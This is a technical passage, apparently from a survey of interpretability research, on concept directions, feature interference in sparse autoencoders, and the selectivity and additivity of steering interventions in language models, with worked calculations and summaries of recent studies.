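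### Eight languages in three newer models

The inner product and the arguments for it date from 2023 and 2024, and the original test included only four language pairs. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to all 28 pairs of eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Four of the languages are Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four are Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese).

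Some contrasts would overlap even if all eight languages had orthogonal vectors of equal length. English⇒French and French⇒German, for example, would have a cosine of −0.5 because French appears in both. The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs, of which 168 share a language, so the test of separability depends on the other 210 pairs.

Most contrasts without a shared language were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. In Qwen3-4B, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish text, while the male⇒female direction did not. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, so they base their conclusion on which contrasts overlap. They describe the languages as largely separable but not independent.

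Random noise would be unlikely to follow the relationships between languages. However, related languages also share spellings, so the same token may appear in the word lists for two of them, which could create overlap by itself. The weak direction for Dutch⇒Swedish is also hard to interpret because the researchers used Google Translate for both languages, as well as for Italian and Portuguese, whereas the words for the other four languages came from a bilingual dictionary. They also found that the languages in each family form the corners of a simplex, a generalized triangle, but the critics of the hierarchy study had obtained simplices from nonsense categories.

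### From right angles to independence

An analyst who finds two orthogonal directions and concludes that the concepts are independent relies on four premises:

1. Each direction represents its concept and nothing else.
2. The inner product used to measure the angle is causal.
3. Concepts with orthogonal directions are causally separable.
4. Causally separable concepts are statistically independent.

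Whether a direction represents only its concept depends on the word pairs used to estimate it. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over many pairs removes such incidental relationships, though pronoun⇒possessive in the LLaMA-2 test had only four pairs. The choice of inner product depends on the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so the resulting right angles are not independent evidence for that assumption.

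Under a causal inner product, separable concepts are orthogonal by definition, but orthogonal concepts are not necessarily separable. In hierarchical orthogonality, for example, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal", yet the two concepts can't vary independently, since nothing can be a bird without being an animal.

Causal separability doesn't imply statistical independence either. It requires only that every combination of values is possible, whereas independence depends on how often each combination occurs. In case 1 of the worked example, past tense and positive sentiment were causally separable but still had 0.53 bits of mutual information.

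Even without considering concepts, orthogonality does not guarantee that readings along two directions are independent. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, show this with a vector drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere. Its coordinates, which are readings along perpendicular axes, are uncorrelated but dependent because their squares must add up to one. The effect is small in a large network, since the correlation between the squares of two coordinates in d dimensions is −1/(d − 1), or about −0.0002 when d is 4,096. Correlated concepts, as in case 1, are a much bigger practical problem.

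Teneggi and Sulam also show that the converse fails. Two directions that are not orthogonal can give independent readings if the rest of the vector varies in a way that cancels their overlap. They therefore test independence directly in image classifiers. Their method works like a series of bets against the claim that a classifier's output is independent of a concept. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. At a 5% error rate, the test rejects independence once the bettor has 20 times the starting money.

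## Interference when features outnumber dimensions

Park and colleagues measured the angles between 27 concepts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where all 27 could have been orthogonal. The features in a full dictionary can't all be orthogonal, because a space with d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. One SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 65,536 features for activation vectors with 2,304 entries. Many of these features have to overlap, so reading or changing one partly involves others. This effect is called *interference*.

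### Coherence and the Welch bound

*Coherence* measures how much a whole set of directions overlaps. For n vectors f₁, …, fₙ of length one, the *maximum coherence* is the largest overlap between any two of them,

μ_max = max |fᵢ · fⱼ|, with i ≠ j,

and the *mean coherence* is the average squared overlap,

μ = Σ (fᵢ · fⱼ)² / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. The *Welch bound* gives the smallest value that μ can take when n is larger than d:

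μ ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

The proof uses an n by n table of all the overlaps, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero because the vectors lie in d dimensions. The squares of d numbers with a fixed sum are smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/d. This sum of squares also equals the sum of the squared entries in the table, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/d − n for the pairs. For instance, three directions in a plane have a mean coherence of at least 0.25, and directions 120 degrees apart reach this minimum because each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

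For 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the bound on μ is 0.00042, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0205, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees. An overlap of that size is small, but each feature has 65,535 others to overlap with, and its squared overlaps with them add up to at least 27.4 on average, compared with 1 for its squared overlap with itself.

Random directions do almost as well as the best possible arrangement. Their average squared overlap is 1/d, which gives a sum of 28.4, about 4% above the minimum. A training penalty therefore can't reduce the average much below that of random directions, although it can spread out features that have clustered. Some pairs of random directions overlap more than average, and the largest overlap among the 2.1 billion pairs would typically be about 0.13.

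### Sparsity and thresholds

Suppose that K features are active, each with strength 1, and that their overlaps are positive or negative at random. Reading the activation vector along fᵢ gives the strength of feature i plus its overlaps with the other active features, which typically add up to about μ√K in size. If all 65,536 features were active, this interference would be about 5.2, five times the signal. With 20 active features, it would be about 0.09. In this example, nearly perpendicular feature directions keep interference small only if most features are inactive.

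Sparsity alone is not enough either. With 20 active features, each reading is off by about 0.09, but the squared errors across all 65,536 readings add up to about 550. The active features contribute only 20 to the sum of squares, so a later layer that used all the readings unchanged would receive mostly noise.

A threshold removes nearly all of the interference. If the network sets every reading below 0.5 to zero, and the interference roughly follows a bell curve, an inactive feature gets through on about one input in 650. But with 100 active features, the same threshold lets through about 475 inactive ones on every input. Neural networks often apply such a threshold by adding a negative constant, called a bias, and then using a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Many SAEs keep only the K highest scores, which has a similar effect.

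*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) draws the same distinction. When features far outnumber dimensions, the lower bound on overlap rules out linear readings with errors much smaller than 1/√d. It doesn't rule out identifying which features are active, because that only requires total interference to stay below the threshold's margin.

These calculations describe typical inputs. For a guarantee that covers every combination of active features, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) compares a feature's squared length with the sum of its largest overlaps. Imagine the best case, where every overlap has the minimum size of 0.0205. With k features active, the reading for an active feature could fall to 1 − 0.0205(k − 1), and the reading for an inactive one could rise to 0.0205k. A threshold fits between the two only if k is at most 24. (Sparse recovery theory, which asks whether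 a decomposition is unique, arrives at the same number.)

Combining features takes more dimensions than reading them. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) estimates how many dimensions a single layer of thresholds needs when k features are active and their directions are random. If there are k⁴ features in total, recovering the active ones takes about 18k log k dimensions, and detecting whether two given features are both active takes about 50k log k. For an SAE with 65,536 (16⁴) features, 16 of them active, this gives roughly 800 and 2,200 dimensions. Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be more than enough for the first task and barely enough for the second. The constants apply to large random codes, so they are only a rough guide to a trained network.

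### A bound on intervention error

According to the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, the processes that make up a system do not inform or influence one another. For example, a town's altitude affects its temperature, but rebuilding the town further up a mountain doesn't change how temperature falls with height. The independence is between mechanisms, so the variables they produce can still be statistically dependent, as altitude and temperature strongly are.

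Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, apply the principle to features. Changing one feature should leave the effects of the others alone, and they propose to achieve this by making feature directions almost orthogonal. Their theorem links the two. It assumes that an activation vector is a weighted sum of features,

h = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ.

The correct output depends on the strengths z, while the model's output depends on the readings fⱼ · h, which include the overlaps. In both cases, a linear map A turns these values into scores, and an exponential-family formula turns the scores into probabilities, as in the last step of a language model.

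Now add δ to one feature and compare the two resulting lists of output probabilities. Overlap makes the readings wrong by some amount, A multiplies that error by at most ‖A‖ (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector), and converting scores to probabilities at least halves it. Suppose also that K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths that have mean zero and variance σ². The squared distance between the two lists, averaged over inputs and over the choice of feature, is then at most

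½ ‖A‖² · (n − 1)μ · (Kσ² + δ²).

The theorem's upper bound on the error shrinks as features overlap less. But (n − 1)μ, the sum of squared overlaps per feature, can't fall below 27.4 for an SAE of this size. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities never exceeds 2, so the theorem is informative only if ‖A‖²(Kσ² + δ²) is below about 0.15. With 20 active features and σ = δ = 1, this requires ‖A‖ to be below 0.083, and features would then hardly affect the output.

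The bound is loose because the model in the theorem reads every feature linearly, without a threshold, so the small errors from all the inactive features add up. In Miller and colleagues' simulation, with 12 features in 8 dimensions, less overlap reduced the mismatch, but the bound was again loose. The theorem gives us reason to expect that reducing overlap helps, but the bound is too loose to estimate how much.

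Even perfect orthogonality would not guarantee independent mechanisms. In case 3 of the worked example, u and v were orthogonal, but the effect of A on the output depended entirely on B. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that features contribute additively to the scores.

### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues took an existing SAE that keeps the 20 strongest features and trained it further on maths problems. They added a penalty to its reconstruction error, equal to λ times the sum of squared overlaps between 1,024 features drawn at random at each step. They repeated this with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then inserted each SAE after layer 13 of Gemma's 26, so that all information had to pass through it. Finally, they froze the feature directions and trained small adjustments elsewhere to let the model adapt.

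Overlap fell with each increase in λ. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, did not change significantly.

The main test swapped one person's name for another. The researchers found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 problems about a male character. They gave the character each of the 12 names in turn and tried to replace it with each of the other 11, making 3,960 test problems. Each swap set the old name's feature to zero and added the new name's feature at a strength of 200. Without a penalty, the new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers. With the strictest penalty, it appeared in 74.9%, and the maths was about as accurate as before.

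Miller and colleagues also measured side effects by calculating what share of the original answer's tokens remained in the same order and how much the mix of active SAE features changed (zero means no change).

| Penalty λ | Share of original answer kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty did best on both measures, but only by a small margin, and the two middle penalties did worse than no penalty. If overlap were the main cause of side effects, the side effects should have shrunk as overlap did. The researchers acknowledge that the middle results are inconclusive. They trained only one model per setting, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

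The stable maths scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. As Miller and colleagues point out, the character's name doesn't affect the answer to the problem, so the test doesn't change anything the answer depends on. Changing a quantity in the problem while leaving everything else intact would be harder. The strict penalty also had a drawback, since the SAE trained with it used only about two thirds as many features as the unpenalised one.

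In one informal example, researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman. They present this as a successful local edit because it left the arithmetic intact. The example also shows that the feature's effect depended on context, since later layers combined it with surrounding text where a person was expected.

The basic result carried over to Llama 3.2 1B. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strictest settings removed the old name more reliably.

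### Overlap that inputs use

The penalty treats a given overlap the same way whether the two features are often active together or never. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that this measures only the potential for interference. They define the *effective interference* between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ,

where ρ is the overlap fᵢ · fⱼ, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. The formula comes from the squared length of a sum. If two features have strengths zᵢ and zⱼ, the squared length of their combined contribution is

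zᵢ² + zⱼ² + 2ρᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ,

and effective interference is the average of ρᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over the data. It is *constructive* if positive, meaning that the two contributions reinforce each other, and *destructive* if negative, meaning that they partly cancel. Neither word implies that the effect is good or bad for the network.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference from coherence.

| Pair of features | Overlap ρ | Both active π | Average product M | Effective interference | Squared overlap |
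|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" as the current word | 0.8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.64 |
| Recipe and unit of measurement | 0.05 | 20% | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Chemistry and poetry | 0.05 | 0.2% | 400 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |

A penalty on squared overlap counts the weekday pair 256 times as heavily as either of the others, even though a word is never both Monday and Tuesday. The recipe pair's overlap is small but matters constantly. Chemistry and poetry have the same effective interference as the recipe pair, but it is concentrated in a few inputs, where its effect is 100 times as strong. Someone worried about rare failures should therefore look at the three factors separately, as Costa and Tolooshams recommend, rather than at their product.

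### Four ways for an SAE to accommodate overlap

An SAE's encoder computes a score for feature i by taking the dot product of the activation vector with an encoder direction wᵢ and adding a bias. If another active feature overlaps with wᵢ, it leaks into the score. Costa and Tolooshams work out four ways to offset the leak. Case 2 of the worked example, where u and v are 60 degrees apart and A and B are each on half the time, is small enough to show all four. Reading along u gives A + 0.5B, so when A is on, the score is 1 if B is off and 1.5 if B is on.

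- **Orthogonal directions.** Training can turn u and v until they are at right angles, and the leak disappears. If the encoder and decoder must share directions of length one and there is no bias, training pushes features this way, but only on inputs where both are active.
- **Bias.** When A is on, B adds 0.25 on average. A bias of −0.25 cancels the average, leaving scores of 0.75 and 1.25.
- **Gain.** The encoder can use a shorter vector. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 gives 0.8 and 1.2, which again average 1.
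- **Separate encoder directions.** The encoder can read along w = (4/3)u − (2/3)v, which ignores v, while the decoder continues to use u and v. The score is then exactly 1, and the directions still overlap.

Bias and gain correct only the average, so some interference remains on each input. Separate encoder directions can remove interference within any linearly independent group of features, but each group needs different directions, and the SAE has only one encoder for all the groups.

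Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained four kinds of SAE on its 768-dimensional activation vectors. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. If all features were equally common, a given pair would be active together on about one input in 172,000, so most overlaps would seldom matter.

In the most constrained SAEs, overlap across the whole dictionary grew during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training separated the features that occurred together but allowed the others to overlap. When the SAEs could also learn a bias or a gain, the learned values were close to the theory's predictions in most cases. When the encoder directions were separate from the decoder's, features that were often active together overlapped positively in the decoder but had little effect on each other's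 scores.

The remaining interference was large. In the SAEs with separate encoder directions, the constructive and destructive terms together were roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed vector, and 15–25% remained after they partly cancelled. SAEs without separate encoder directions were less accurate. One type of SAE left 8.3% of the variance unexplained with separate encoder directions and 11.8% in the most constrained version. Independently trained SAEs for Pythia and Gemma showed similar patterns, as did SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits.

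These figures describe how an SAE divides a vector. Costa and Tolooshams caution that the figures don't establish whether the features are meaningful or what they do to the model's output. A different SAE for the same layer could divide the vector differently and have different interference.

### Correlated features that help each other

Overlap can also be useful to the network. If two words always occur together with equal strengths f₁ and f₂, a network could store them along orthogonal directions of length one, or store both along the same direction, each with a squared length of ½. In the second case, reading the first word gives ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals f₁. Interference supplies half of the correct answer, and the network uses half as much total squared weight and one dimension instead of two.

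*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests this idea on real text. For each Wikipedia passage, Prieto and colleagues listed which of 10,000 common words appeared, then trained a small network to compress these lists and reconstruct them using a ReLU. The features are known because they are the words. The representations of months overlapped with those of the seasonal words they occur with, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared in a passage, their contributions nearly cancelled and did not produce a false positive.

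The clearest example is "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct the word from a list containing only that word, but in real passages it explained more than half of the word's variance. Overlap with other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that mentioned the Beatles. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the same overlap produced a false signal, but the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of it.

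Such sharing was more common when the network had few dimensions for many words and when it was trained with *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. Filtering out interference takes a total squared weight of about one per feature, whereas relying on correlations takes about one per dimension. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Frequent words depended less on filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a purely linear reading could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed the threshold.

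This can mislead anyone who studies one feature at a time. The score for "Beatles" depends on its context as much as on the word itself, so an analyst who tested the word alone would conclude that the network had not stored it. A sensible arrangement of words can also mislead, because words formed meaningful clusters even when the network reconstructed them poorly.

Some vectors overlap because they share information the network uses, not because their features interfere. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the direction from one American city to another. Nearby cities had similar vectors because the network stored each city's map coordinates, even though no two cities were correlated in the data. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only the coordinates. A penalty that pushed all the city vectors apart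 would damage the coordinates the network uses to calculate directions.

### Which overlap to penalise

Penalising all overlap has the advantage of not depending on a choice of text, unlike effective interference and the separability index.

A penalty on all overlap also doesn't distinguish harmful overlap from harmless or useful overlap. The Welch bound means that even the best directions would overlap only slightly less than random ones, most pairs of features are rarely active together, and some of the overlap between related features carries information. Effective interference is the better guide for reading features on text similar to the analyst's sample.

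Steering is different because it creates combinations of features that the data don't contain. In the table above, "Monday" and "Tuesday" have no effective interference, but their overlap is 0.8. Adding 1 to the strength of "Monday" therefore raises the reading for "Tuesday" by 0.8, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Miller and colleagues added names with a strength of 200. Even at the minimum overlap of 0.0205, this shifts a typical reading of another feature by about 4. Whether that matters depends on how strong the features normally are.

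Steering can work even if the dictionary as a whole isn't nearly orthogonal, because the only overlaps that matter are those between the steered direction and features that later layers might respond to. If the analyst lists fewer than 2,304 features to protect, and their directions and the steered one are linearly independent, some steering vector changes the intended reading without changing any of the listed ones. The vector w did this for two features. It is hard to know which features to list, and to keep the correction small enough that it doesn't disturb the unlisted ones.

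The two studies don't settle which penalty to use. Miller and colleagues penalised every overlap but did not try weighting the penalty by how often features are active together, and Costa and Tolooshams did not steer a model. Repeating the name swaps with a weighted penalty would compare the two directly, especially if the swaps included names that never appear in the same passage of the training text.

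## Additive and selective effects under steering

A feature is *selective* if steering it changes its own concept and no other, which is usually what someone steering it wants. Two features have *additive* effects if steering both changes every concept by the sum of the changes from steering each alone. Mueller and colleagues call this property *disjointness*. People who steer two features at once want additivity because it lets them predict the combined result from the separate ones.

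Write Δ(A → C) for the change in the score of concept C when someone steers feature A. Feature A is selective if

Δ(A → C) = 0 for every concept C other than its own,

and features A and B are additive if, for every concept C,

Δ(A and B → C) = Δ(A → C) + Δ(B → C).

Effects can be additive without being selective, or selective without being additive. In case 2 of the worked example, with directions 60 degrees apart, the effects added but were not selective. Suppose instead that features A and B each raise only their own output, by 1, but A's effect doubles when B is on. If both start off, steering either one alone changes only its own output, so each passes a test of selectivity. Steering both together raises A's output by 2 rather than 1, so the effects are not additive.

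Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. Researchers usually use *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is a probability. Log-odds of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 88% and 98%. If two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0, each alone raises the probability by 38 percentage points, but together they raise it by only 48. The combined rise is smaller than the sum because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but someone working with probabilities would wrongly conclude that the features interfere with each other.

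### Interaction in a two-by-two table

The simplest test of additivity needs four measurements, one for each combination of two features. The *interaction* is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

interaction = (both on) − (only A on) − (only B on) + (both off).

| Log-odds of the output | Both off | Only A on | Only B on | Both on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
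| Additive example | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Example with an interaction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

An analyst who measured only the first three columns could not tell the two rows apart.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, use a general version of this calculation. It works for any number of variables with any number of values, and for vectors as well as single numbers. With two variables, the *interaction decomposition* writes each entry as

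L(a, b) = m + m_A(a) + m_B(b) + m_AB(a, b),

where m is the mean of all the entries, m_A and m_B are the contributions of each variable alone, and m_AB is whatever remains. Each contribution has to average to zero over each of its variables, which makes the decomposition unique.

The mean of the second row of the table is 2. Switching A on adds 1 to the mean and switching it off subtracts 1. For B, the amount is 1.5. The remaining component is +0.5 when A and B match and −0.5 when they differ. With both on, the sum is 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5. The remaining component is a quarter of the interaction, which is 2, because the decomposition spreads the interaction over all four entries.

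More variables add components for triples, quadruples and so on. But if the effects of twenty on/off features are additive, only 21 components can be nonzero, the mean and one for each feature. The averages weight every combination equally, even those that are rare in real text, so a correlation between two features does not create an interaction.

### When log-odds add

At the last layer of a language model, the log-odds of one word y against another word y′ are λ(x) · (γ(y) − γ(y′)), where λ(x) is the activation vector for the text x and γ(y) is the output vector for y. Suppose that the text has two parts that can vary, x₁ and x₂. The activation vector then has its own interaction decomposition,

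λ(x₁, x₂) = λ₀ + λ₁(x₁) + λ₂(x₂) + λ₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Taking the dot product of each term with γ(y) − γ(y′) decomposes the log-odds. The interaction component of the log-odds is therefore λ₁₂ · (γ(y) − γ(y′)), and the effects of x₁ and x₂ are additive if and only if this is zero.

Trager and colleagues connect this to a property of the probabilities that they call *relative causal independence*:

P(y | x₁, x₂) = f(y, x₁) · g(y, x₂) · h(x₁, x₂).

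The factor h does not depend on y, so it cancels when we divide the probability of one word by that of another. By their theorem, relative causal independence holds over a set of words if and only if λ₁₂ is orthogonal to the difference between the output vectors of every two words in the set. The theorem also covers texts with further parts, which may interact with x₁ or x₂ as long as x₁ and x₂ do not interact with each other.

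The word "relative" matters because the probabilities themselves need not split into separate factors. In the additive row of the table, switching A on raises the probability from 50% to 73% when B is off, and from 88% to 95% when B is on. The odds are multiplied by 2.7 in both cases, but the probability is multiplied by 1.46 in the first case and by only 1.08 in the second.

In a well-trained model, the effects of x₁ and x₂ should add when the two are independent clues to the same answer. For example, a review might have two sentences whose sentiments are independent given the reviewer's overall verdict. By Bayes' theorem, each sentence then adds its own amount to the log-odds of a good verdict. If the second sentence might say that the first was sarcastic, the clues interact, and a model that ignored the interaction would make worse predictions.

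This condition does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates at the output, unlike the angle between two concept directions, and it does not require λ₁ and λ₂ to be orthogonal. Trager and colleagues note that additivity depends on parallel differences rather than lengths or angles. For instance, the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" have no interaction component exactly when they form a parallelogram, so that woman − man equals queen − king.

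Selectivity requires a further condition. Suppose the output also has two parts, and x₁ should affect only the first and x₂ only the second. Trager and colleagues show that the interaction terms must then vanish, and each input part's contribution must be orthogonal to the output component for the other part. Case 2 had no interaction, but it failed the second condition because A's direction had a dot product of 0.5 with the direction along which the network read B.

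They also trained a small transformer to predict one number from two others, each between 1 and 10, using data in which the two inputs were independent given the answer. As predicted, the relevant part of the activation vectors showed little interaction between the inputs, but this was also true before training, because an untrained transformer already treats separate tokens roughly additively. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that the independent variables no longer matched the tokens, the additive structure appeared only with training. When the data had no such independent variables, training destroyed the initial additivity. An analyst who finds additive effects should therefore check whether an untrained network has them too.

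The theorem applies only to the vector just before the output. In case 3, h = A·u + B·v had no interaction component, but the later layers multiplied the two readings and created an interaction of 1. We have to run the later layers to learn whether effects add when someone steers an earlier layer.

### Four concepts in 382,459 sentences

Mueller and colleagues ran such a test in December 2025. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

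The researchers also controlled how often two values occurred together. In the main experiments, they correlated the science domain with positive sentiment at strengths from 0 to 1. They varied this correlation only in the SAEs' training data. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed, and the test sentences had no built-in correlations.

They trained four types of SAE, which make different assumptions about how a layer stores concepts:

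- **ReLU SAEs** set negative scores to zero and penalise large ones.
- **Top-K SAEs** keep a fixed number of the highest scores.
- **SpADE SAEs** score features by distance rather than by dot product, which allows for more irregular shapes.
- **Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs)** learn from the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences. In theory, they can recover concepts even when the concepts are correlated.

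For comparison, they used supervised probes, the raw neurons, a random SAE, and published SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text.

The researchers first computed the *mean correlation coefficient*, which takes the feature that correlates best with each concept value and averages those correlations. Probes scored highest unless the correlation between concepts in the training data exceeded 0.9, and SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were generally the best of the unsupervised methods. Scores for probes and SpADE SAEs held steady until the training correlation passed 0.5, while SSAE scores held steady even at a correlation of 1. The SAE scores were still far from perfect, so the researchers looked for the reason.

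They measured how important each feature is for predicting each concept. A feature's *disentanglement* is 1 if it helps predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. A concept's *completeness* is 1 if a single feature predicts it, and falls as the prediction depends on more features. Disentanglement was high for every type of SAE, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the features. But completeness was low. For most of the SAEs, adding features to a probe kept helping until it had about ten, and helped little after that.

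On this evidence, most features represented one concept, though most concepts were split across several features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. They thought any failure would come from a single feature being too weak to change its concept.

### Side effects of steering

For each concept value, the researchers steered the feature that correlated best with it by setting that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They also added back the part of the activation vector that the SAE did not reconstruct, so that SAE errors would not count as effects of steering. They then used probes at the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

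Writing Δ(i → j) for the effect on value j of steering the feature for value i, the two scores are

selectivity of i = |Δ(i → i)| / Σ |Δ(i → j)|,

independence of i = |Δ(i → i)| / Σ |Δ(j → i)|.

Both sums run over the values j of the other three concepts, so steering towards science is not penalized for making news less likely. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target with its side effects, while independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects that other concepts' features have on it. A selectivity of 1 means the target effect is as large as all the side effects combined, and a perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score. Case 2, with a target effect of 1 and a single side effect of 0.5, would score 2.

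The table gives the mean scores, with the highest in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE type | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
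| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every mean is below 1, and most are below 0.5. The features raised their own concepts but also changed many others. Stronger correlation in the training data did not have a consistent effect. With Top-K SAEs, for example, it lowered mean selectivity in Pythia and raised it in Gemma.

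The number of concepts tested affects how low these scores are. A sentiment feature has eight possible side effects (two for voice, two for tense and four for domain), so a selectivity of 0.25 means the average side effect is half as large as the target effect. At 0.84, the average side effect is about 15% as large. A feature that changed all nine values equally would score 0.125. Testing more concepts can only add to the sum of side effects, so scores from different sets of concepts aren't comparable.

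Mueller and colleagues take the highest scores as a sign that SAEs recover at least one concept selectively. This seems generous, because even at the best selectivity, 1.29, the side effects add up to 78% of the target effect.

### Additivity despite the side effects

To test additivity, the researchers steered two features in separate runs, added up the changes in log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both together. They used five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the feature's highest value, and two target values, science and positive sentiment. The sums matched the combined changes almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 24 comparisons. An R² of 1 would mean that the sums account for all the variation in the combined changes.

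These figures are consistent with small interactions. The steering strengths span a factor of fifty, so most of the variation in the effects comes from differences in strength. If effects grew in proportion to strength and every joint effect were 10% larger than the sum of the separate ones, R² would still be about 0.98.

The perfect scores for SSAEs are also less informative than the others. SSAEs steer the final layer, and the probes measure the effect at that same layer, so there is little or no network in between to produce an interaction. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs provide better evidence because they steer the middle layer, and the later layers could have made the two features interact.

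Additive and unselective effects are compatible because a linear system always adds effects, however widely it spreads them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses an approximation that helps to explain this. If someone adds a small multiple α of a direction d to the activation vector h, a later quantity φ changes by about

Δφ ≈ α · (∇φ(h) · d),

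where the gradient ∇φ(h) is the direction in which φ rises fastest. When someone adds two directions at once, the formula gives the sum of the two separate changes. But unless the gradient is orthogonal to d, steering along d changes φ, whether or not the analyst intended it to. Small effects should therefore add in any smooth network, even along random directions. The surprise in Mueller and colleagues' result is that additivity held at five times a feature's highest value, where the approximation could easily have failed.

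They describe additive features as acting on subspaces that don't overlap. Their test doesn't establish this, because the overlapping directions in case 2 would pass it perfectly. Training an SAE to make its directions orthogonal, as in the previous section, would remove that kind of overlap but still might not make steering selective. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that even orthogonal directions can affect each other in later layers. They proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the reading along the other unchanged throughout the network.

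The side effects may also come from the choice of feature, since the feature that correlates best with a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen by *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a probe's score at the final layer. Steering these features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower, and the effects were still additive. Most concepts were split across about ten features, so steering a suitable group might work better than steering a single feature, but these experiments did not test that.

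Some of the side effects may also reflect what the model has learned. Scientific writing uses the passive voice more than most other writing, so steering a model towards science might reasonably make the passive more likely. Such an effect counts against the SAE in these scores, although a more accurate "science" feature might produce it too.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their grammar covers a much narrower range of text than SAEs normally process, and that they tested only four concepts, each with a few fixed values. The results are therefore better evidence that selectivity can fail than of how often it fails. Mueller and colleagues also report selectivity at only one steering strength, well beyond anything in the training data. Shi and colleagues recommend measuring the target effect at several strengths, along with the effects on behaviour that should stay the same and any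 loss of general ability. They note that researchers can report a large effect on the target without measuring selectivity.

### Changing one fact about a city

Earlier studies had tested selectivity with less extreme interventions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from facts about 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, and several hundred verbs, physical objects and occupations. The facts about each city are its country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

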